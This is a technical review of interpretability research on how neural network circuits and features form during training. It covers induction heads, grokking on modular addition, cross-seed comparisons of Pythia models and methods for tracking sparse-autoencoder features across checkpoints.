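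Bruijns and colleagues have come closest to testing this so far. In their experiment, gradually changing the proportions of two copying tasks led to more separate circuits. The tasks themselves stayed the same, so it was not a direct test.

Network size may also select for modularity. The number of possible interactions between weights grows much faster than the number of weights, so the easiest solutions to find in a large network may be those where most interactions are close to zero. If so, larger networks should be more modular than smaller ones, which researchers could test by training the same architecture at several sizes.

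### What the theorems leave out

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, argues that the theorems concern which information a learner keeps, not how the learner encodes it. This is the most important criticism for anyone studying parts.

In the die example, a network could represent the bias with one neuron, spread it over a thousand, or carry all 500 rolls forward without computing the bias. The guarantee holds for all three networks because the bias can be calculated from their activations, but their parts have almost nothing in common.

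Wentworth agreed with this criticism. He replied that his earlier results had left encoding aside, and that encoding had since become his main focus. The theorems he and Lorell published in 2025 are still about information.

The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Wentworth answered that physics provides a division because causes act locally, so it would make little sense to use variables that each mix five patches of space that are far apart. Each patch can still be described in many ways, but he argued that the choice of description doesn't affect which abstractions are natural. One reviewer had doubts, since physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass, which combines the positions of all of them.

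Even if Wentworth is right about this, the choice he sets aside is the one that matters for a network's parts. Two neurons contain the same information whether they hold a and b or a + b and a − b, but the choice determines whether each neuron has a separate function.

### Similar representations, different neurons

Two networks can therefore agree in some respects and differ in others. Suppose two language models both complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They could agree about any of the following:

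- *Concepts:* Both represent the same properties of the text, such as which name has already occurred twice.
- *Algorithms:* Both go through the same steps, such as finding the repeated name and then copying the other one.
- *Components:* In both, heads in corresponding layers do the same jobs.

The clearest theoretical result about concepts comes from deep linear networks. Saxe and colleagues show that the similarity between any two items in the middle layer is the same in every such network that solves a given task with the smallest possible weights. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the canary's cosine similarity is about 0.37 with the salmon and 0.14 with the oak, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The individual neurons can still differ completely between networks, because rotating the middle layer's activations leaves all these similarities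 unchanged. Networks that start from small random weights end up close to such a solution, while networks that start from large ones can compute the same function with different similarities.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom a network has without the restriction on weights. For any invertible matrix Q, changing the first layer's weights from W₁ to QW₁ and the second layer's from W₂ to W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. They chose weights that arranged the middle-layer representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task perfectly.

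Networks that compute the same function can therefore have different representations. Braun and colleagues find that requiring networks to resist noise in their weights forces their representations to be similar. This is because each layer multiplies the errors made by the other, so large weights make the noise worse. Requiring networks to resist noise in their inputs or perform well on new examples doesn't have this effect. Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

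In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than simply predicting their average. With a single rotation fitted on one batch of activations, it worked almost as well on the second model as on the first. This suggests that the models had very similar features pointing in different directions.

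Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The rotations looked completely random, but 98% of the features in one model's dictionary already pointed in roughly the same direction as a feature in another's, without any rotation. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should leave almost no such matches. The result is best treated as provisional until someone explains this.

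### Fifty training runs

The largest public comparison across seeds is by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. With the original models, this makes 50 runs. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the text was shuffled into batches, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

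Most runs developed in much the same way. Models of every size started to beat chance on test questions at around step 1,000. The researchers trained probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names and sentiment. Probe scores started rising at about the same step and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little variation between seeds.

Only two runs were clear outliers, both of models with 410 million parameters. Their loss suddenly jumped during training and their final accuracy was lower. Statistics of their weights, such as how much the weights varied, differed from those of the other runs long before performance fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from these statistics, so the statistics would have been little use as an early warning.

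Even among the ordinary runs, two models could reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The score peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the models initially preferred the same wrong answers, then settled at about 0.5.

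This study is good evidence that the same concepts become readable at about the same time in different models. It doesn't show whether the models represent those concepts in the same directions, because the researchers trained a new probe for each model, and each probe could find a concept in whatever directions that model used. The researchers also didn't compare the models' circuits.

### Attention heads across training runs

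Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared components directly in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained up to 50 copies of small transformers from different seeds, and five copies of a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so they matched each head to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy.

In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had larger differences between their most and least stable layers. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, but the researchers measured it with a different score that ignores rotations, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

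Part of the drop in the middle layers could come from the method. Choosing the best match favours layers where many heads behave alike, because almost any head there will have a close match in another copy. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were also the least similar to others in their own layer. Attention patterns also show only where a head gets its information, and two heads could attend to the same tokens but pass on different information.

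Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the attention heads considerably more similar across copies in the deeper models, with almost no effect on prediction quality. The same data can therefore produce more or less repeatable parts depending on this training setting. This fits the result that small weights leave less freedom in linear networks, although those networks have no attention heads.

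In McCann's experiments, small transformers that had learned the same bracket-matching task also appeared to rely on their components to different degrees. The networks had two layers of four heads each and tracked three types of bracket. McCann aligned them as closely as possible, then used the effect of removing each component from one network to predict the effects in the others. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were only 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance.

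### When the heads change but the algorithm stays

Components can also change within a single run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several circuits through the checkpoints of the Pythia models. The circuit they studied most closely completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, and it works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most of the models also heads that detect duplicates, find that "John" has occurred before.
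2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Copy suppression heads separately lower the probability of the repeated name.

In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head was a successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday". It lost most of that role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took on more of it. The model's performance remained stable throughout.

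To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers measured each step's contribution at each checkpoint. For example, they disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name-movers and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting all the earlier heads. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

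This is the best evidence here that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. If the result holds more widely, researchers may be able to predict that some head will copy names, but not which one. However, Tigges and colleagues tested the full algorithm on only one simple task in one family of models, and they didn't compare models trained with different random seeds. The shares also don't rule out contributions from other mechanisms.

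They also found that the set of components in a circuit could change considerably, sometimes late in training. Some of this change may be measurement error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which rerunning the same circuit-finding method on the same data gave substantially different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), searches of the same Pythia model with different inputs also found different circuits, but these shared a core of connections that accounted for most of the behaviour.

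### When a head changes its job

A head can also remain important while its function changes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The likely candidates were induction heads, which continue repeated text, and function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To identify function-vector heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task, inserted it into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

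Across seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No heads were observed changing in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function that function-vector heads perform. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The researchers doubt this, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance a lot. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which is a problem for the stepping-stone explanation. The researchers leave the most direct test, preventing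 induction heads from forming, for future work.

Tigges and colleagues found that small and large models used much the same algorithm for the sentences about John and Mary. For learning from examples, however, the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads depended on the model's size. In the smallest Pythia model, both types of head mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did hardly more damage than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

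## How a circuit comes together: induction heads and modular addition

Some heads start out as induction heads and later change function. Researchers have closely studied how induction heads form, along with a circuit that small transformers use for modular addition. In both cases, performance stayed flat for a while and then improved suddenly. Researchers mainly disagree about what happens inside the network before the improvement.

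### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "The Dursleys" and later says "The Durs". A model can guess that "leys" comes next even if it has never seen the name before. If A stands for "urs" and B for "leys", the text has the form A B … A, and the answer is B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers find this answer:

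1. At B's position, a previous-token head attends to A and copies information about A into the residual stream. The position now holds two facts: the token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head, which is in a later layer, looks for a position whose previous token was A. The key at B's position matches.
3. The induction head copies B from that position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

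Without the first step, the key at B's position would contain information only about B. A search for A would find the first A, and the head would copy A instead of B. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two attention layers to form an induction head.

This rule works for any A and B, so researchers test for induction heads with random tokens, where nothing memorised can help. They repeat a random sequence and check where each head attends during the second copy. This is the prefix-matching score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as

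I = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1)

where N is the length of the sequence before it repeats and a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5, and the second A, at position 6, should attend to B at position 2. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the probability of the token it attends to.

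A second score measures in-context learning, the ability that induction heads might explain. The score is the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. It is negative when the model makes good use of the extra text. A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

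### When induction heads form

In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the size of the in-context-learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then barely changed. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. In Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear slightly earlier, at about 2.1 billion tokens.

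Induction heads would explain how individual predictions changed. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at predicting "leys" in later mentions of the Dursleys. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All this evidence is about timing, and Olsson and colleagues point out that something else could have caused both changes. For example, the model might learn at this point how to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so two changes could look simultaneous when they weren't.

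They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the "smeared key" version, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If s is 0, the key at B's position is A's key, so a single layer can do what usually takes two. If induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, this change should make one-layer models improve too and deeper models improve earlier, and both happened.

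The smeared-key experiment changed when induction heads could form, and the timing of in-context learning changed with them. Ablation couldn't have shown this, because removing a head from a finished model only shows that the model relies on the head now. The ability might have developed in some other way and moved to that head later. The experiment isn't conclusive, since smeared keys may also make it easier to learn other mechanisms that depend on pairs of neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones.

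"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, which supports the proposal. The claim has held up less well for large models, at least for learning a task from examples, where Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more. The first study measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in its context than early ones, which can improve without the model getting better at learning tasks.

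The narrower claim that induction heads continue repeated sequences has held up better. Bajaj and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. The instruction-tuned Qwen model assigned the word that had followed the first occurrence a probability of 0.0042 with one induction head removed and 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing random heads instead usually raised this probability. Llama had only a slight preference for that following word even with all its heads, so models differ in how much they use induction on this test.

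### Adding numbers on a circle

The second circuit does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around at 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking.

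Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles, and checks which answer fits. A 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°, shows the steps for 9 + 5:

1. The network represents 9 by the cosine and sine of 270°, which are 0 and −1, and 5 by the cosine and sine of 150°, which are −0.87 and 0.5.
2. It combines them with the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
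3. It scores every possible answer c by the cosine of 60° − 30°c. The right answer, 2, scores 1.

The wrong answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, only slightly below the right answer's score. The network widens the gap by adding several versions of the calculation, each with a different frequency. The frequency is the number of turns the full range of numbers makes around the circle. If a second version of the clock makes five turns, so that each hour is 150°, answers 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the scores from both versions are added, the right answer scores 2, answers 1 and 3 score 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, score 1.

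The transformer relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 turns. Removing any one of them from its output raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons in its MLP layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The neurons therefore form recognisable groups, but someone who listed the concepts in the task, such as "first number" and "total", would not have predicted them.

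### Why test accuracy jumps

Knowing the finished circuit let Nanda and colleagues go back and measure how it formed. They defined two progress measures, numbers that change gradually while the circuit forms:

- *Restricted loss* keeps only the parts of the output that carry the sum at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. It shows how well the addition circuit would do by itself.
- *Excluded loss* removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, using only training pairs. It shows how well the network would do from memory.

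These measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit had largely formed before test accuracy improved. The network's output is the sum of a contribution from the circuit and one from the weights that memorised the training pairs. On a pair the network has never seen, the memorised part doesn't help and can favour a wrong answer. If the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3 but memorisation adds 5 to a wrong one, the network gets the pair wrong. It still does if the circuit's lead grows to 4, but once the memorised contribution falls below 4, it gets the pair right. Accuracy depends only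 on which answer scores highest, so it can jump when many pairs become correct at around the same time.

Weight decay shrinks the memorised part. Memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than the circuit does, but the network can't drop what it has memorised until the circuit can replace it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty didn't grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

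*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) has since described this as a competition between a solution that memorises and one that generalises. It studies small two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, and compares solutions by the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights nearby. The solution that generalises has a lower coefficient, so the theory favours it, but the theory doesn't predict when training will move from one solution to the other.

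Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict the timing either, because restricted loss uses the five key frequencies, which they identified from the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 3,000 wouldn't have known which of the 56 possible frequencies to keep. This is a clear case of the problem Barez and colleagues describe, where researchers find a precursor only after they know what it led to.

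An easier solution seems to delay a better one in other tasks too. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one before. They first learned how often each token occurred in the current sequence, and only later, and quite suddenly, learned how often each pair occurred. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. What a network has already learned can therefore slow the formation of the next part as well as help it.

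### Gradual growth or one joint step

A sudden improvement can have at least two explanations. The pieces of a circuit might all develop steadily but improve performance only when they are nearly complete. Or performance might not improve until the missing pieces happen to form together.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found evidence for steady growth. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. Labels were assigned randomly in each sequence, so the model couldn't memorise them. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time because the model was guessing between the two labels it had just seen. It then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

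Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their contributions were largely additive. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together did about as well. When the researchers trained new networks with only one active head in the second layer, every head learned the task, but more slowly.

To find out why the improvement was sudden, they used a method they call clamping. During training, they replaced the output of some steps with the correct result, so that the network had to learn only the remaining steps. This separated the circuit into three pieces:

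- *Previous token:* attending to the previous token and copying it forward.
- *Matching:* finding the position whose previous token matches the current one.
- *Copying:* moving the label from that position to the output.

When the researchers supplied two of these pieces, the network learned the third along a smooth or nearly smooth curve, with no long plateau. When they supplied only the first, learning the other two still produced a sudden change.

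The change is sudden because the pieces multiply, as the layers of a deep linear network do, and no chance event is needed. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a small mathematical model. Its simplest version trains three numbers, a, b and c, to have a product of 1. Under gradient descent, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc), so it hardly changes while b and c are small. If all three start at 0.1, the product stays below 0.1 until about t = 8 and then passes 0.9 by t = 10. If b and c are 1 from the start, a grows smoothly and reaches 0.5 by t = 0.6.

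This also partly explains how the data affect timing. More kinds of character delayed the circuit by slowing matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing copying. So for this small task, researchers who know the circuit's pieces can use the data to help predict when it forms.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues for the other explanation. In this account, pieces that are useful on their own form early, but the last step requires all the missing pieces to align at once. Getting all but one right brings no benefit. If each of three missing pieces independently has a 10% chance of aligning at any attempt, the chance that all three align at once is 1 in 1,000. The expected wait therefore grows exponentially with the number of missing pieces.

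Dong tested whether real circuits still partly work when one part is missing by removing attention heads from Pythia models of three sizes, at five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000. The tests covered seven abilities, including copying, counting and subject–verb agreement. Dong reports 120 combinations, although three sizes, five checkpoints and seven abilities make 105. Only 32 were usable, because the model had to have the ability and at least two heads had to be individually necessary for it. If a circuit had K parts that each contributed equally, removing one would leave 1 − 1/K of the ability, or between 50% and 83% for these circuits. Removing one part actually left a median of 17%, and all 32 results were below the prediction. Removing a random head that wasn't one of the parts left 100%. Dong had also set a stricter standard in advance, that at most 25% of the ability be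 left, and 22 of the 32 met it.

This is weaker evidence for joint assembly than it looks. Dong counts a head as a part only if the model can't do without it, so we would expect removing one to do a lot of damage. The experiment also tests how a finished circuit works, which may differ from how it formed. In the example with a, b and c, setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero, even though all three grew gradually.

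Another of Dong's experiments directly tested how circuits form. Small transformers had to report whether the number of 1s among certain bits was odd or even, a task where knowing all but one of those bits is useless. Dong first trained networks on some of the bits and then measured how long they took to learn the rest. With three bits missing, the median was 4,550 steps for a three-bit task, 6,225 for a four-bit task and 5,412 for a five-bit task. The time seemed to depend on the number of missing bits and not on the size of the circuit, but the uncertainty was large, and all three intervals included the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The task rules out partial credit by design, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true of circuits in language models.

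Dong's theory also depends on an assumption about mixing that nobody has proved for transformers. Until the circuit forms, the randomness of training has to move the weights enough to explore the network's current state thoroughly. The chance that the circuit forms is then the same at every moment, however long it has been missing. Waiting times in Dong's hardest small tasks fit this pattern, but in the easiest ones they were nearly the same in every run, as steady growth would predict. Dong treats the fit as a consistency check, not a proof, and adds that the exponential difficulty of tasks without partial credit rests on separate theorems.

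The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Singh and colleagues found that the effects of parallel heads add up, while those of successive steps inside one circuit multiply. Dong's claim is about steps that all have to work. Dong also found that parallel heads compensate for one another. By the end of training in two larger Pythia models, removing any single head left copying accuracy unchanged at 95%.

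Researchers still disagree about how much the last step depends on chance. Dong estimates that each extra piece multiplies the wait by at least 11 in the odd-or-even task but only by about 1.26 in Pythia, and concludes that real circuits don't form by blind search. A better test would measure how long after the previous-token head the induction head forms, across many training runs. This gap should vary widely if the last step is mostly luck, but should be similar in every run if the pieces grow steadily.

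### When structure comes before the ability

In both circuits, some of the parts formed before performance improved. Something similar happens when language models learn grammar, and in that case researchers have tested whether the early structure was necessary.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, an early language model that learns by guessing hidden words. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to the words it is grammatically linked to. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". The researchers measured how often attention picked out the right grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability separately, using pairs of sentences in which only one was acceptable.

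They also needed a consistent way to date a sudden change in a score f. They chose the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

which is the gain just after t minus the gain just before. If a score goes from 55% to 56% and then to 70%, the value at the middle checkpoint is 14 − 1 = 13 points.

The attention pattern appeared first, and the jump in grammatical ability followed. Both happened during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, at about the same time in three runs with different seeds. When Chen and colleagues penalized attention to grammatically linked words throughout training, neither the pattern nor the jump appeared. This is much stronger evidence that the ability depends on the pattern than the order alone. But the penalty may have done other damage, because the words linked to a noun also help predict it in ways unrelated to grammar.

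Rewarding the pattern throughout training improved the loss early on but led to a worse model later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another strategy, which the suppressed models learned at around step 6,000. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, models with a stronger pattern were not better at grammar. The pattern may have to reach a certain level for grammatical ability to develop, with no benefit beyond that.

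Factual recall could develop in a similar order. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model needs the fact and a way to move information about the tower to the end of the sentence. The same mechanism could serve many facts, so it might well form before the model knows most of them. Accuracy on factual questions can't show whether it does, because a model gets the question wrong whether it lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

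### Finding sudden learning in a smooth loss

In all these cases, researchers knew which ability to look for. Under the quantization model, a smooth loss curve may hide many other sudden gains. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that looks for such gains without a predefined list of skills.

One example may depend on several skills, which splitting the loss by example can't separate. Getting the tens digit of 147 + 238 right means adding 4 and 3 and also carrying the 1 from 7 + 8. POLCA therefore also splits the loss by direction in the space of weights. It works in three steps.

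It first chooses directions by finding, at each checkpoint, those along which the slope of the loss changes fastest, leaving out any it already has. Many of these only reflect weights bouncing back and forth, so it discards any direction along which the loss didn't fall over the whole run.

Second, it estimates how much movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. For an example x and a direction b, this is roughly

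(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.2 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.1 along another, where it is +2. Leaving out the correction, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve would show only a fall of 0.4.

Third, it adds up these changes over training, which gives each example one curve per direction. It then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a sudden change a hidden breakthrough if it starts, on average, after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

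The researchers tested POLCA on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as tens and hundreds. POLCA found these positions as well as carrying, which the ordinary curves did not reveal. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model.

Unlike restricted loss, POLCA doesn't need a circuit that someone has already worked out. It outputs a group of examples and a direction in the weights, so a person still has to name the skill the examples share and find the components that carry it out. POLCA also assumes that learning a skill moves the weights along a fairly constant direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge may not always be true.

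## Following concepts from one checkpoint to the next

POLCA can date a sudden gain in a skill, but it doesn't show which concepts the network represents. To find those, a researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on every checkpoint, look for a feature that responds to plural nouns, for example, and note when it first appears. This is manageable for one concept chosen in advance but much harder for thousands of features, because feature 312 in one SAE has no particular connection with feature 312 in another.

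### The correspondence problem

The problem arises partly because directions in the model's activations move during training. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token. At one checkpoint, plural nouns push it in the direction (1, 0), and at the next in the direction (0, 1). If the later layers have adjusted, the model treats plural nouns as before. But the first checkpoint's SAE detects plural nouns from the first number only, so it misses them at the second checkpoint. Someone comparing the directions would conclude that one feature had vanished and a new one had formed.

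McCann measured this effect in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by training an SAE on one of two checkpoints, steps 3,000 and 143,000, and testing it on both. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than the average activation. The SAE scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of activations, the second score rose to 0.73. A rotation therefore accounts for much of the change, but not all. It turns every feature together, so it can't correct for features that have moved relative to one another.

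The other cause is the SAEs themselves. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Some features would therefore have no match at the next checkpoint even if the model hadn't changed.

### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced a method called SAE-Track, which keeps the numbering consistent:

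1. Train an SAE on the first checkpoint, starting from random weights.
2. Copy it and continue training the copy on activations from the next checkpoint.
3. Repeat until the last checkpoint.

Feature 312 keeps the same number at every checkpoint, but its direction can change as the model changes. The method also takes little compute. In one example, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one needed at most 15 million.

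Xu and colleagues justify this with a proof that one training step changes the activations by at most ηLG. Here η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient, and L is the most the activations can change per unit change in the weights. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on the change between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that features can merge or change meaning in these gaps, and that strict tracking from the first checkpoint isn't possible.

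In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, SAEs found features for single tokens, such as "century", at step 0, as they can even in random networks. Features for broader concepts came later, such as one for user authentication that responds to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". Other features changed meaning. One responded to "firm" in every sense at step 0, including "a firm threat", but by the end of training its strongest examples were all about companies.

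To measure how gradually features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activate a feature most at the final checkpoint and went back to see how similar the model's activations on them had been earlier:

progress = average similarity among these inputs − average similarity among random inputs

Progress rose smoothly for most concepts. But this measure can mislead when almost all activations point the same way, as they did early in the training of one GPT-2 model. If the activations for random inputs have a similarity of 0.99, no feature's progress can exceed 0.01, so every feature seems to disappear at once.

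A feature's direction in the SAE often kept turning after its meaning had settled, that is, after the inputs that activated it most had stopped changing. The directions fully stabilised only late in training. Xu and colleagues checked whether this pattern came from the order in which they trained the SAEs by starting with the final checkpoint and working backwards. The overall pattern was the same, so the order is an unlikely cause. But in both versions each SAE inherits its features from the SAE at a neighbouring checkpoint, which could make the features look more continuous than they are.

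*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) supports the finding without using SAEs. It follows OpenCoder-1.5B through 35 checkpoints and finds that behaviour settles while the neurons responsible for it keep changing. It tests each concept with generated Python prompts and takes every measurement twice, using the difference between the two readings to estimate noise. Between neighbouring checkpoints, a concept's pattern of neurons changed by 8.56 times the noise early in training, and still by 3.56 times at about 84 billion tokens. The measurements are already precise enough, so researchers would need checkpoints less than 1,000 steps apart to date the changes more exactly.

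### Matching features by when they activate

Researchers can also train the SAEs separately and ignore their directions when matching features. They run both checkpoints on the same text, record how strongly each feature activates on every token, and pair features whose strengths rise and fall together. Suppose an early feature has strengths of 2, 0, 3 and 0 on "dogs", "table", "cats" and "ran". A later feature with strengths of 4, 0, 6 and 0 is a perfect match, even if its direction is different.

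Comparing directions as well gives more information. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) sorts features into four groups:

- *Preserved:* the direction and the inputs that activate the feature are both similar.
- *Rotated:* the direction has changed, but the feature has a similar role.
- *Repurposed:* the direction and the inputs have both changed.
- *New:* the feature has no earlier counterpart.

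Activation patterns alone can't distinguish repurposed features from new ones, because neither kind has an earlier feature that activates on the same inputs. A researcher needs some other link between the checkpoints, such as the consistent feature numbering in SAE-Track. SAEs trained separately can also learn different features because of their random seeds, so when a feature has no earlier match, the model may have learned something new or the earlier SAE may have missed it.

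### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Researchers run every checkpoint on the same text and train the crosscoder on all the activations together. If aₜ(x) is the list of activations at checkpoint t on input x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + b)

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

The first line combines all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f(x). Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E, b is a list of constants, and σ sets weak values to zero. The second line reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the shared strengths, using that checkpoint's own decoder matrix Dₜ and constants cₜ. Column i of Dₜ, written dₜᵢ, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training minimises

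Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)·‖dₜᵢ‖)

As in an ordinary SAE, the first sum rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. In the simplest version, Ω(z) = z, the L1 penalty.

The length of dₜᵢ, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint t. The table gives invented norms for three features.

| Feature | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 143,000 | Interpretation |
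|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "dogs" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Present from the start, then fades |
| Plural nouns | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Appears and persists |
| Long repeated passages | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Appears and vanishes |

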